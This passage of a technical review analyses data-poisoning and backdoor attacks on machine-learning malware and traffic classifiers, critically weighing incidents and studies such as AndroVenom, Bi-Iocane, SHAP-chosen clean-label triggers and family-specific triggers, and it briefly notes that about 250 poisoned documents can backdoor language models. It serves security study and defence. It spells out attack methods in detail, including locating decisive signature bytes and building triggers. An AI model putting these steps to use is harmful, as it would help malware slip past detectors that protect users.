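Microsoft's account is first-hand and gives dates and numbers. However, the attacker changed a database of signatures, which are fixed patterns, and Batchelder and Jia did not show that any learned model had changed. They also examined reports sent through an anonymity network and found no sign that somebody was sending Microsoft false reports from customers' computers.

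Kaspersky says it suffered the same kind of attack a few months earlier. Its co-founder Eugene Kaspersky wrote in *The abracadabra of anonymous sources* that in November 2012 the company's products flagged programs from three online services, including the game platform Steam. Over several months, the company had received a few dozen copies of these programs with malicious code added, and had stored them in its malware database. The false alarms began when the services released updates. The system did not recognize the new versions, so it compared them with its database, found close matches and flagged them.

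This is closer to how a learned model behaves, because the error spread from stored examples to new files that resembled them. But he described a comparison with a database rather than a trained classifier, and published no measurements. Other companies reported similar problems. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that doctored samples had arrived in waves, usually four a year, for about four years, and that they stopped after the company added filters and improved its engine.

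### An unproven allegation

Nobody has publicly established who made these files. In August 2015, Reuters' *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) reported claims by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had tricked competitors' products into flagging harmless files, and that Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks himself. The fuller version in iTnews, *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, places the campaign's peak between 2009 and 2013.

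The former employees described a method like the one Microsoft had seen. Engineers would add bad code to a common program and send the result anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals' engines would flag both the doctored file and the original. The former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking the company to the Microsoft case.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations false and said that its 2010 test was a one-time experiment with harmless files, which it had made public. Sharov, who runs a competing firm, also had doubts and questioned the timing of the story. The allegation comes from two anonymous witnesses, and no published file or record settles whether it is true. Even if it is, it concerns engines that flagged particular files and is not evidence about learned models.

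### Broken ransomware on VirusTotal

ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the US research organisation MITRE, includes a case called "VirusTotal Poisoning" from researchers at the security company McAfee. Somebody had taken one sample of a common ransomware family, made many variants of it with a tool that rewrites program code automatically, and uploaded them to VirusTotal. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, all the variants had the same compile time. Several vendors classified them as members of the family, although most of the variants would not run.

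It is less clear that anything was poisoned in the sense used here. The variants came from real ransomware, so "malicious" was arguably a fair label even for the broken ones. Damage to the family label is more likely, since a model that learns the family from many near-copies of one sample may learn that sample's quirks. The Adversarial Threat Matrix's *added VirusTotal case-study*, from the project that preceded ATLAS, describes the variants as poisoning the dataset behind the models. Another version in the Adversarial Threat Matrix describes them as poisoning the models themselves, and lists "None" as its source. The evidence covers how vendors labelled the files and does not show that a model behaved differently afterwards.

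### Making harmless apps look malicious

Two studies from 2026 go further than the recorded incidents by training models on false labels and measuring the result. The first, *Trust Under Siege* by Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, introduced the term "label spoofing" and AndroVenom, an attack on Android malware classifiers.

The attacker unpacks a harmless app, adds a small file that many antivirus engines already detect as malware, then repacks and signs the app. The app never uses the added file, so it remains harmless. The engines correctly detect the file, but the resulting label applies to the whole app. The attacker puts the file in a part of the package that common feature extractors ignore, so the classifier receives the app's original features with the label "malicious".

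Lan and colleagues tested this on VirusTotal with 160 apps. All of them were flagged, by an average of 13 of 62 engines. As a control, the researchers submitted 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and repacked without adding anything. No engine flagged any of these, which makes it fairly certain that the added file caused the detections. An average of 13 is enough to meet a developer's threshold of four or ten engines, but not one of 20, which Lan and colleagues describe as a common sign of true malware.

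They did not want to contaminate public data any further, so they asked VirusTotal to delete the 160 apps and simulated the rest of the attack. They used about 41,000 apps, half of them malware, and trained on 80% of them. To imitate an availability attack, they picked harmless apps from the training set at random and changed their labels to "malicious". This is a fair imitation because the real attack would also leave the features unchanged. Since the apps were picked at random, the experiment measures how well classifiers cope with random label errors, which developers face even without an attacker.

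The classifiers used three sets of features. Drebin records permissions, function calls and network addresses, MaMaDroid records which calls follow which, and MalScan measures how central sensitive functions are in the app's call graph. For each classifier, the researchers set the cut-off so that it raised false alarms on 0.1% of harmless apps, and then measured how much malware it caught:

| Classifier | No poison | 1% of training set | 10% | 20% |
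|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% | 23.4% |
| Drebin, boosted trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% | 7.9% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% | 40.8% |
| MalScan, random forest | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% | 56.2% |

Lan and colleagues claim that poisoning 1% of the samples is enough to cause a denial of service. The table supports this only for the neural network, whose detection rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. Even that result is uncertain, because the network's detection rate varied by about 13 points between repetitions of the experiment. The other four classifiers lost between one and four points. With a looser limit of 1% false alarms, no classifier lost more than about two points at this poisoning rate.

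Higher poisoning rates can substantially increase false alarms. When the linear classifier had to catch 95% of malware, its false alarm rate rose from 1.7% without poison to 2.2% with 1% poison and 12.0% with 20%. The boosted trees' false alarm rate rose less, from 0.6% to 3.0% at the highest poisoning rate. An attacker would also need to upload many files to poison a large training set. In the experiment, 1% was 328 apps, but in a training set of ten million files it would be 100,000.

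The targeted version of the attack needs far fewer poisoned apps. The attacker makes several slightly different copies of one harmless app, gets antivirus engines to flag them all, and waits for a classifier to learn that anything resembling the app is malware. The attacker can make the copies differ by adding function calls that never run. Lan and colleagues simulated this with TikTok by changing feature values directly, without building the apps. Five copies, or 0.015% of the training set, were enough to make four of the five classifiers flag the original app in all ten repetitions. The fifth, a neural network, flagged it in eight.

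Those results hold for the looser limit of 1% false alarms. At 0.1%, the five copies never worked against the linear classifier or the boosted trees. Against the trees, the attack success rate rose to 80% with 100 copies, but the linear classifier still labeled TikTok correctly after 1,000. Vendors want very few false alarms, so the stricter limit is probably closer to practice. All of these figures come from a single target app, and another might be easier or harder to attack, depending on how closely it already resembles malware.

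A defender can exploit the fact that repacking an app destroys the developer's digital signature, which the attacker cannot recreate. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep lists of legitimate apps' original signatures. A dataset builder could use these to set aside any copy of a known app signed by someone else. A feature extractor that also processed the ignored part of the package would detect the added file, but the model would then have to learn how the file should affect its classification.

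### False labels in both directions

The second study, by Yang and colleagues, presents Bi-Iocane, an attack that removes the need for a part of the file that the classifier ignores. Here too, the attacker tries to pass malware off as benign. The attack exploits a difference between antivirus engines and learned classifiers. An engine often labels a file by matching a few bytes to a known pattern. A learned classifier combines information from large parts of the file, so changing a few bytes hardly affects it. The attacker can therefore change the label while barely changing how the classifier represents the file.

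The attacker finds the bytes that trigger detection by overwriting part of a detected file, checking whether the engine still flags it, and halving the search range each time. The experiments used files of up to one megabyte, or about $2^{20}$ bytes, so finding one decisive byte should take about 20 scans, and the measured average was 19.2. Changing the decisive bytes can make malware look benign, and copying a short sequence from around them into a harmless program can make that program look malicious.

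Yang and colleagues ran 13 commercial and free engines on their own computers. The first kind of change worked on 91% of malware on average, and on 83% for the most resistant engine. The second worked on an average of 86% of harmless programs across the ten engines for which they found a usable sequence, or 66% across all 13 if the other three are counted as failures.

They then combined the 13 engines into one labelling source, which labels a file benign if no engine flags it and malicious otherwise. In the notation above, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$. An attacker therefore needs to fool only one engine to have a harmless program labelled malicious, but all 13 to have malware labelled benign. If each engine misses 91% of the altered malware independently of the others, only $0.91^{13}$, or about 29%, would get past all 13. The true share may be higher, since engines tend to fail on the same files.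 Yang and colleagues report that all the labels flipped for the 60 targets in the main experiment, so its success rates apply only once an attacker has obtained the false label.

The 60 targets were 30 pieces of malware and 30 harmless programs. For each one, the researchers added between 5 and 100 mislabelled near-copies to a training set drawn from 241,070 Windows files. They then retrained eight detectors and tested them on the unaltered targets. The detectors variously used summary statistics, raw bytes, sequences of instructions, call graphs or pictures made from the file's contents.

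| Copies per target | Share of training set, one target | Share, all 60 targets | Malware passed as benign | Harmless programs flagged | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 54.2% | 58.3% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 69.6% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 83.7% | 80.4% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 85.4% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 96.7% | 87.5% | 92.1% |

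The 0.06% poisoning rate that Yang and colleagues emphasise alongside their 92.08% success rate is for one target. The detectors that produced the 92.08% were trained on poison for all 60 targets, which made up 3.7% of the training set. A separate experiment shows the effect of a 0.06% rate alone. The researchers poisoned the training set for a single file, once for the ransomware WannaCry and once for a harmless security program. At the highest rate, all eight detectors misjudged the file in both cases. This is strong evidence for the method, although it comes from two files.

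The attack had little effect on files other than its targets. Averaged over the eight detectors, F1 on ordinary test files never fell by more than 0.15 percentage points, so a vendor who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice the attack. Because the effect is so narrow, the attacker has to prepare a new batch of copies for every target. Six general defences helped only a little, and the attack's average success rate under the 13-engine rule stayed above 82% with each of them.

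The success with malware may matter less in practice than the table suggests. The engines already recognised all 30 pieces of malware in their original form, so a customer who also runs an ordinary antivirus engine would still be protected if a poisoned classifier let them through. The vendor's feed might also contain the original file with its correct label, which would work against the poison. In the experiment, the detectors never learned from the originals because the targets came from the test files.

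### What the test on VirusTotal confirmed

Yang and colleagues also submitted the 60 files to VirusTotal before and after altering them. The harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 25.9, well above any of the usual thresholds. The malware fell from an average of 52.4 detections to 29.4, still far too many for a benign label. Only the attack on harmless programs worked against a real labelling service. This fits the counting rule, under which an attacker needs to fool only a few engines to have a harmless file labelled malicious, but nearly all of them to have malware labelled benign.

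Both changes were larger than we would expect from independent engines. The researchers had found usable sequences for only ten engines, but about 26 flagged the altered harmless programs. The malware lost 23 detections, although they had studied 13 engines. A likely reason is that several engines on VirusTotal share technology or patterns. According to iTnews, vendors have licensed each other's engines and exchanged samples for years. An attacker who studies one engine may therefore gain several votes at once, much as in the example with the copied verdicts.

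Yang and colleagues estimate that altering the decisive bytes for about 70 engines would still change only a tiny part of the file, so complete success on VirusTotal may be feasible, though they did not try it. The number of altered bytes is probably less of an obstacle than finding the decisive ones for every engine, including some engines that run only in the vendor's cloud and may change their verdict later. In tests by Yang and colleagues, some malware still triggered an engine after 20 changes, and they counted these files as failures.

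Neither study shows a vendor collecting the altered files and training on them. Lan and colleagues simulated that step, and Yang and colleagues assumed it. The assumption is reasonable for public datasets whose builders take their files and labels straight from VirusTotal. Antivirus companies also have private sources, lists of known clean files and analysts, and outsiders don't know how much weight they give to VirusTotal's verdicts. The incidents of 2012 and 2013 show that doctored files can get into vendors' systems, and the two studies show that such files would mislead a classifier trained on them, but no published case shows both happening together.

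### False reports from users

If a mail filter learns from its users' reports, an attacker can open an account and submit false ones. In the overview *Attacks against machine learning*, Google security researcher Bursztein (2018) described mass false reports aimed at Gmail's spam filter. His account is good evidence that spammers attempt this on a large scale, since Google can see the reports. It does not show that the false reports mistrained the filter, and no published measurement shows Gmail's model changing.

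The attack works best when few honest users vote. Suppose a filter already sends a certain kind of spam to the spam folder. Most recipients never look there, so they submit no new reports about it. A spammer can send such a message to accounts they control, open those accounts' spam folders and mark it as legitimate. If 2,000 of these accounts vote and only 50 honest users report the message as spam, about 98% of the votes are false, even if millions of people received it. The number of accounts the spammer needs therefore depends on how many honest people vote, and hardly at all on how many use the service.

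A provider can give less weight to new accounts, or to accounts whose past reports disagreed with those of other users. The spammer then needs old or stolen accounts, or has to report honestly for a while to build trust. Parikh (2018), in *Protecting the Protector*, a talk on Windows Defender, mentions a similar effort by attackers, who used artificial traffic designed to give a digital certificate a good reputation quickly.

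### What analysts can teach a detector by mistake

Security analysts are harder to impersonate, and they examine each case before deciding. But their verdicts are not fully independent of the engines, because an analyst who is unsure about a file will often look it up on VirusTotal. If the file is one of Lan and colleagues' apps, the analyst sees about 13 detections and a consistent family name, and may well confirm the false label. A dataset builder who then treats the analyst's verdict as a second opinion counts the engines' mistake twice.

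An attacker can also mislead a detector through analysts who make no mistakes at all. Many security teams get more alerts than they can handle, and a triage model can help by learning from past verdicts which alerts to show first. In its simplest form, such a model scores a type of alert by the share that turned out to be real attacks. If analysts have found $r$ real attacks and $h$ harmless events, the score is

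$$s = \frac{r}{r + h}.$$

With 20 real attacks and 30 harmless events, the score is 0.40. Suppose the attacker now triggers another 150 alerts of the same type with harmless traffic. The analysts investigate them, correctly close them as harmless, and the score drops to $20/200 = 0.10$. If the team has told the model to hide everything below 0.20, the next real attack of this type will not reach an analyst. In general, to push the score below a cut-off $t$ the attacker needs more than

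$$\frac{r(1-t)}{t} - h$$

harmless alerts, which in this example is 50.

This is a clean-label attack, so more careful analysts would not prevent it. However, the attacker must make the harmless alerts resemble the later attack in the features the model uses, and a sudden run of 50 similar false alarms may make the team curious. A real triage model would also use more than one feature, which could help it tell the decoys from the attack. The calculation shows only that the mechanism is possible. Direct experiments on false labels during active learning come from malware classification, where Lan and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that made an Android classifier worse overall.

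## Planting a backdoor with correctly labelled files

A clean-label backdoor does not require the labelling source to make a mistake. The attacker uploads harmless programs that contain a trigger, then puts the same trigger into malware after the vendor has retrained the detector.

### Why a correct label can mislead

Suppose a classifier treats a whole trigger as a single yes-or-no feature and weighs it by how often it occurs in each class. The training set holds equal numbers of benign and malicious files. Of the ordinary files, $b$ benign and $m$ malicious ones happen to carry the trigger, and the attacker adds $n$ benign files that carry it. With one added to each count to avoid dividing by zero, the trigger contributes

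$$w = \ln\frac{m+1}{b+n+1}$$

to a file's log-odds, the logarithm of how much more likely the file is to be malicious than benign.

If no ordinary file carries the trigger, 6,000 poisoning samples give $w = -8.7$. Malware whose other features add up to $+5$ has a 99.3% predicted probability of being malicious. Adding the trigger lowers the sum to $-3.7$ and the probability to about 2%. But if 3,000 malicious files in the training set already carry the trigger, $w$ is only $-0.7$ and the probability stays near 99%. The attack therefore works best with a pattern that has never appeared in malware, so the attacker releases no malware with the trigger until the model has been trained.

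Most real classifiers are harder to fool than this because they weigh all features together. A harmless program usually has many other features that mark it as harmless, so the model can classify it correctly without learning the trigger. *RAMP* (2026), a paper on backdoors in malware detectors, describes clean-label attacks as stealthier than attacks with flipped labels but substantially harder to carry out.

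### Choosing a trigger with feature attributions

Severi and colleagues choose the trigger with SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method that divides a model's output for one file among the file's features:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_j \phi_j(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the log-odds that file $x$ is malicious, $\phi_0$ is a baseline, and $\phi_j(x)$ is feature $j$'s contribution. A positive contribution pushes the score towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "benign".

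To find these shares, SHAP measures how the output changes as the features are revealed one at a time, and averages the changes over every possible order. Suppose a model has two features and a baseline of 0. Revealing only A moves the output to $-1$, revealing only B leaves it at 0, and revealing both moves it to $-3$. If A comes first, A accounts for $-1$ and B for $-2$. If B comes first, B accounts for 0 and A for $-3$. On average, A gets $-2$ and B gets $-1$. With thousands of features there are too many orders to try, so the software uses approximations, or shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

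The attacker computes SHAP values for many files and adds them up for each feature. Severi and colleagues then build triggers in two ways. Their "independent" method ignores the signs of the SHAP values and picks the features with the most influence overall. It then chooses a value for each feature separately, either the rarest in the data or a common one that has had little influence in either direction. After three or four features, no file in the data has the same combination, and the trigger no longer resembles any real program.

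The "combined" method keeps to combinations that do exist:

1. Find the feature that pushes most strongly towards "benign".
2. Pick a value of that feature that is common and also pushes towards "benign".
3. Set aside every file that doesn't have this value.
4. Repeat with the remaining files until the trigger is large enough.

For triggers of up to 32 features, this leaves hundreds or thousands of real files that already match. The trigger's values are compatible because they occur together in real programs. The poisoned files also resemble ordinary ones, which makes them harder for data filters to find.

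### Results when any feature can change

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on EMBER, a public dataset of features from 1.1 million Windows programs. The training set had 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malware. At least 40 antivirus engines had flagged each malicious one, so the original labels were unusually reliable. The detectors were a LightGBM model with 100 decision trees and a four-layer neural network. The researchers counted only malware that a clean model caught, so each success means the backdoor changed the verdict.

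The table gives the average attack success rate against LightGBM over five runs. The independent triggers in it use common values with little influence.

| Poisoning samples | Share of training set | Independent, 4 features | Independent, 8 features | Independent, 16 features | Combined, 8 features | Combined, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.25% | 34.1% | 69.1% | 97.5% | 50.5% | 99.2% |
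| 3,000 | 0.5% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 99.0% | 62.7% | 99.3% |
| 6,000 | 1% | 59.7% | 97.2% | over 99.9% | 76.3% | 99.9% |
| 12,000 | 2% | 79.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 82.2% | over 99.9% |

A larger trigger helps more than more files. 1,500 files with a 16-feature trigger did better than 12,000 files with a four-feature trigger. The neural network was harder to backdoor and needed larger triggers. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the combined method succeeded with 88.9% of malware using 16 features, 94.9% using 32 and 99.2% using 128.

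The vendor would not have noticed the backdoor from ordinary test results, because LightGBM's accuracy on clean files and its false alarm rate each changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

### What is left when the files have to work

In those tests the attacker could set any feature to any value found in benign files. A tool that edits real Windows programs could control only 17 of the 2,351 features. The next table compares the two situations at a poisoning rate of 1%, using figures from different parts of the paper by Severi and colleagues.

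| Detector and trigger | 16 features, free choice | Limited to the 17 editable features |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, independent, common values | over 99.9% | 44.2% |
| LightGBM, independent, rare values | 99.8% | 40.7% |
| LightGBM, combined | 99.9% | 16.8% |
| Neural network, independent, rare values | 66.5% | 59.0% |
| Neural network, combined | 88.9% | 15.4% |

Severi and colleagues call the attack "slightly" less effective under this limit, but these figures show a much larger loss for LightGBM. With twice as many poisoning samples, they say, success against LightGBM was comparable to that of the unrestricted attack at 1%. An attacker who could only query the model and edit the 17 features still succeeded with 55% of malware, and they describe this attacker as slightly weaker than one who can compute SHAP values directly. That is hard to reconcile with the 44.2% in the table. In any case,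 the combined trigger lost the most effectiveness, so an attacker who wants to hide from data filters must accept a much lower success rate.

The attack is even less effective when the attacker knows less. The weakest attacker tested used the 17 features, a neural network as a surrogate for LightGBM, and a fifth of the training data. With a combined trigger, this attacker lowered detection of the triggered malware by only about 11% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and by about 40% at 4%.

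To check whether the edited programs still worked, the researchers also tried to put the LightGBM trigger into 100 benign and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox. The trigger fitted into 75 of the benign programs, all of which still looked benign, and two antivirus engines left the labels of the benign files unchanged. Of the malicious programs, 93 behaved maliciously before editing, but only 47 could take the trigger and still behave maliciously. Most of the programs that could not take the trigger were already larger than the file size it required. These losses matter most to an attacker who wants to reuse old malware, because someone writing new malware could design it to fit the trigger.

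The method also worked on other file types. On a set of 10,000 PDF files, half of them malicious, a trigger of 30 features got 79% of malicious files past a random forest at a poisoning rate of 1.5%. Results at lower rates varied widely between runs. On Android, Severi and colleagues let the attacker add only permissions and hardware requirements, which an app declares in a single file, and remove nothing. Adding 30 features got 57% of malware past a linear classifier with over 545,000 features at a poisoning rate of 2%.

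### A backdoor for a single malware family

These triggers protect any malware that carries them, whoever wrote it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, point out that malware authors have little reason to protect other people's malware. A backdoor that works only for one malware family should also change the model less, and so be harder to detect by inspecting the trained model.

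They describe an Android app $x$ by yes-or-no features and the trigger by a list $m$ with a 1 for every feature to switch on. Adding the trigger gives

$$A(x, m) = (1 - m) \odot x + m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Let $T$ be the attacker's own malware, $R$ all other malware and $B$ benign apps. The attacker looks for the trigger that minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\ell\big(A(T,m), \text{benign}\big) + \lambda_2\,\ell\big(A(R,m), \text{malicious}\big) + \lambda_3\,\ell\big(A(B,m), \text{benign}\big) + \lambda_4 \lVert m \rVert_1.$$

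The loss $\ell$ grows as the poisoned model's predictions move away from the verdict given in each pair of brackets. When the trigger is present, the model should therefore accept the attacker's malware family and benign apps but still detect other malware. The size penalty $\lVert m \rVert_1$ keeps the trigger small, and the weights $\lambda$ set the relative importance of the terms. Yang and colleagues gave the attacker's family five times the weight of each of the other two groups.

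The attacker uploads only benign apps, so the vendor's training set contains no malware from other families that carries the trigger and would teach the model to keep flagging such files. The trigger itself therefore has to be selective. It must make the model classify a file as benign only when the file also has the features that the attacker's malware samples already share.

The loss depends on the poisoned model, which in turn depends on the trigger. Yang and colleagues therefore optimise the two in turn on the attacker's own computer:

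1. Start with a random trigger and a new local model, and choose a fixed group of benign apps to carry the trigger.
2. Keep the model fixed and adjust the trigger to reduce the loss on a small batch of apps.
3. Put the new trigger into the chosen benign apps. Keep it fixed and train the model on these apps and ordinary data, all with correct labels.
4. Repeat the last two steps, going through the data up to 200 times.

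The attacker then discards the local model and uploads the benign apps with the final trigger.

### Building the trigger from real app code

Severi and colleagues used only features that an attacker can edit one by one. Yang and colleagues instead copy working pieces of code, which they call gadgets, from benign apps. For example, if the trigger needs a certain function call, they find a benign app that makes it and copy the call along with the code it depends on. This code looks more natural than isolated instructions that do nothing, and taking it only from benign apps avoids accidentally turning a harmless poisoning sample into malware.

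A gadget usually switches on extra features besides the intended one. For each feature in the trigger, the method picks the gadget that adds the fewest extra features. The final trigger consists of the intended features plus the extra ones. The researchers found gadgets for 2,171 of the 10,000 features their classifier used. Collecting them took 144 hours, but the attacker can reuse them for later triggers.

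The test data came from 134,759 benign and 14,775 malicious apps from 2015 and 2016. The detector was a neural network with one hidden layer, and the poisoning rate was 0.1%, or about 100 apps in a training set of roughly 100,000. When the researchers set the features directly, without building apps, the attack succeeded for 74% to 98% of the protected malware across ten families, with an average of 89%. F1 on ordinary apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a clean model.

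The backdoor was only partly selective. The trigger also got other authors' malware past the detector, 33% of it on average and as much as 66% when the backdoor protected one particular family. Yang and colleagues traced the worst cases to families that closely resemble other malware, because their samples share few distinctive features for the trigger to combine with.

They then tested three families with triggers built from gadgets:

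| Family | Trigger size, direct / gadgets | Own malware passed, direct / gadgets | Other malware passed, direct / gadgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobisec | 20 / 31 | 97.9% / 92.5% | 23.4% / 13.3% |
| Leadbolt | 18 / 6 | 92.7% / 79.1% | 8.7% / 4.1% |
| Tencentprotect | 23 / 53 | 95.4% / 92.0% | 50.0% / 41.8% |

Using real code reduced the attack's effectiveness by 3 to 14 percentage points, far less than restricting the attack on LightGBM to 17 features did. This may be because gadgets give access to many more features. However, the datasets and detectors also differ, and some of these triggers are large. An average app in the dataset has about 50 features switched on, so adding 53 could double that number.

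The vendor might already have older, correctly labelled samples of the attacker's malware family. When the researchers added about two thirds of the family's samples to the training data, the attack, again without real code, still succeeded with at least 88% of the rest. Limited data weakened the attack more for some families than for others. With a tenth of the training data, the success rate dropped to 49% for Tencentprotect but was still 95% for Mobisec.

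Yang and colleagues split the apps into training and test sets at random rather than by date, so that changes in malware over time would not affect the results. A real attacker poisons today's training data to protect malware released later, and the malware family may have changed by then.

### Targeting one piece of malware

*Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) narrows the target to a single file. The trigger is three extra sections, which the attacker doesn't optimise. Sections are parts of a Windows program, and extra ones can be added without affecting how it runs. The attacker adds the three sections to the target and to the benign programs whose features are closest to the target's, and the vendor trains on these modified benign programs.

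The researchers tried this on 100 samples from each of 234 malware families, or 23,400 targets, using a version of EMBER with 2,381 features. The table shows the average poisoning rate needed to lower detection to a given level.

| Remaining detection rate | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

In a training set of 600,000 files, poisoning rates of 7.5% and 8.7% amount to 45,000 and 52,200 files. Elsewhere the paper mentions rates of 7.6% and, in the best case, under 4%, so the required rate probably varies considerably between targets. Overall accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point.

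The backdoor may protect more than one file. Shapira and colleagues found that the model still caught other malware, but they checked this only with files that lacked the trigger. In a separate test, they added the trigger to several real samples of the WannaCry ransomware, and at a poisoning rate of 8% the model let all of them through. This suggests that the same trigger can protect multiple files, at least when they are closely related.

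Shapira and colleagues also claim that their attack does 16% better than Severi and colleagues' at a poisoning rate of 4%, when both have to produce working files. The comparison is probably with the attacker who had a surrogate model and a fifth of the data. An attacker with better access, limited to the same 17 features, got 44% of malware past LightGBM at a poisoning rate of 1%, while Shapira and colleagues needed 4.1% to reach about half. A trigger chosen with feature attributions seems to need fewer poisoned files.

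Shapira and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to upload "a few million" files for complete success against a real vendor. They don't show how they got this number, but it is consistent with their results. Three million files would be 7.5% to 8.7% of a training set of about 34 to 40 million, a size that commercial training sets can reach. They suggest using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to spread the uploads over many senders. The attacker could also get the pattern into a popular software library, so that other developers' programs would carry it into the feed. The attacker could then no longer choose benign programs that resemble the target, and the attack was weaker in their tests without that choice. Malware authors might use the library too, and their files, correctly labelled as malicious, would weaken the backdoor.

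### Backdoors in network traffic

An attacker targeting a traffic classifier has less control over feature values, because each data point usually summarises many connections. In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues studied detectors that group a computer's connections to the same port over 30 seconds. The features are totals, minimums and maximums, such as the number of connections or bytes. The attacker can add connections but cannot remove or alter those that other programs make.

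They construct the trigger in five steps:

1. Find the features that matter most for recognising malicious traffic.
2. Choose high values of these features, near the top of the range found in malicious traffic. An attacker can usually reach a high value by adding connections.
3. Find the real malicious data point that comes closest to these values.
4. Extract an uninterrupted series of connections that produces them.
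5. Have software under the attacker's control make the same connections during otherwise benign traffic.

The attack on network traffic works in almost the opposite way to the combined method for files, where the trigger looks benign from the start. The traffic trigger consists of features the model associates with attacks, and the poisoned data teaches the model to treat them as harmless. For this to work, the victim must still label the traffic as benign even though it now contains connections copied from malicious software. If a careful analyst would call such traffic malicious, the attack is no longer clean-label, because it depends on a labelling mistake.

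The main test used traffic from a university network with a botnet on it. When the attacker poisoned 0.1% of the training set, a trigger based on eight features made a decision-tree model misclassify up to 70% of malicious data points. Poisoning 1% raised this to 95%. Decision trees trained on the attacker's own small dataset, without querying the victim's model, picked features that worked at least as well on average as those chosen with SHAP.

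Copied connections can look out of place, so the researchers also generated some of the trigger's fields with a statistical model of normal traffic. These triggers were smaller and worked about as well, but some of the generated connections might be impossible under the rules of TCP.

The attack was much weaker against a detector that learned its own features. This detector compressed blocks of 100 connections into features with an *autoencoder*, a neural network that learns to summarise data and reconstruct it. The autoencoder learns without labels, so the poison could not teach it to associate the trigger with the benign class. Even a trigger that filled half of each block succeeded on only 6.6% of malicious data points at a poisoning rate of 1%, and on 63% at a rate of 10%.

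### Choosing which files and values to use

*Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) treats the choice of feature values as a separate design decision and studies how it affects both the success of the attack and the chance that a data filter will detect it. The paper also compares randomly chosen benign files with benign files that resemble malware.

*RAMP* focuses on which benign files should carry the trigger, and cites earlier work in which benign files that resembled malware made the attack stronger. This is probably because such files have few other features that mark them as harmless, so the model has to rely on the trigger to classify them correctly. Shapira and colleagues also got better results with benign programs close to the target than with random ones. The most dangerous poisoning samples would then be benign files that are hard to classify.

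### Share or number

All these studies report the poisoning rate, but an attacker has to plan how many files to upload. If success depends on the poisoning rate, vendors can partly protect themselves by collecting more data, but this doesn't help if success depends on the number of poisoning samples.

In 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of different sizes, although the larger models were trained on far more text. The attack's success in those models depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

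The formula from the beginning of this section shows that either the number of poisoning samples or their share of the training set could matter for malware classifiers, depending on how often the trigger occurs in ordinary files. Suppose the attacker needs $w = -5$ and no ordinary benign file carries the trigger. If no malware carries it either, 147 poisoning samples are enough, however large the training set is. Now suppose one in 10,000 malicious files carries it. With 300,000 malicious files in the training set, the attacker needs about 4,600 samples, and with 30 million, about 445,000. The required number then grows with the training set, so the share matters rather than the number.

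Backdoors in language models are probably closer to the first case, because the attacker can invent a phrase that hardly anyone else has written. A combination of many file features can also be unique, but the individual values usually aren't. A decision tree splits on one feature at a time, so ordinary files with the same value can weaken the backdoor.

The size of the model may also limit how far the 2025 result applies. Large language models have far more room for rare patterns than the LightGBM detector that Severi and colleagues attacked, which had 100 trees with 31 end points each. Training such a detector adds the splits that most reduce its errors across the whole training set. A rule that affects 1,500 files may reduce errors enough to be given a split among 600,000 files, but not among 60 million, where other rules affect many more.

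An attacker who poisons a language model's training documents can include both the trigger phrase and the text that the model should produce after it. In a clean-label attack on a malware classifier, the attacker can supply only harmless files that the model might classify correctly anyway, and the trigger must later outweigh everything suspicious about the malware.

Across the malware studies, neither the share nor the number predicts success well:

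| Attack and detector | Share of training set | Poisoning samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, Android, gadgets, neural network | 0.1% | about 100 | 79–93% |
| Severi and colleagues, PDF, random forest | 1.5% | at most 150 | 79% |
| Severi and colleagues, Android, linear classifier | 2% | at most 2,600 | 57% |
| Severi and colleagues, Windows, 17 features, LightGBM | 1% | 6,000 | 44% |
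| Shapira and colleagues, Windows, LightGBM | 8.7% | 52,200 | 100% |

The two maximums assume that the whole dataset went into training. The attack with the fewest files was among the most successful, so the trigger's design and the type of detector clearly matter a great deal. Adding more poison can also make an attack less successful. With an independent trigger of 16 features and common values, Severi and colleagues' success against the neural network fell from 79% with 3,000 poisoning samples to 63% with 6,000 and 46% with 12,000. They don't explain the drop, but they note that the trigger's size mattered more for this network than the amount of poison.

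Very small percentages can also be misleading. In one of the 2023 traffic datasets, used to tell chat from video, 0.1% of the training set was a single data point.

Keeping the number of poisoning samples fixed while enlarging the training set would separate the two explanations, but none of the studies in the table did this. In a commercial training set of 100 million files, an attacker would need to upload a million files to reach a poisoning rate of 1%, if the share matters. If only the number matters, the 6,000 files from the EMBER experiment would still be enough.

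## Steering which samples analysts see

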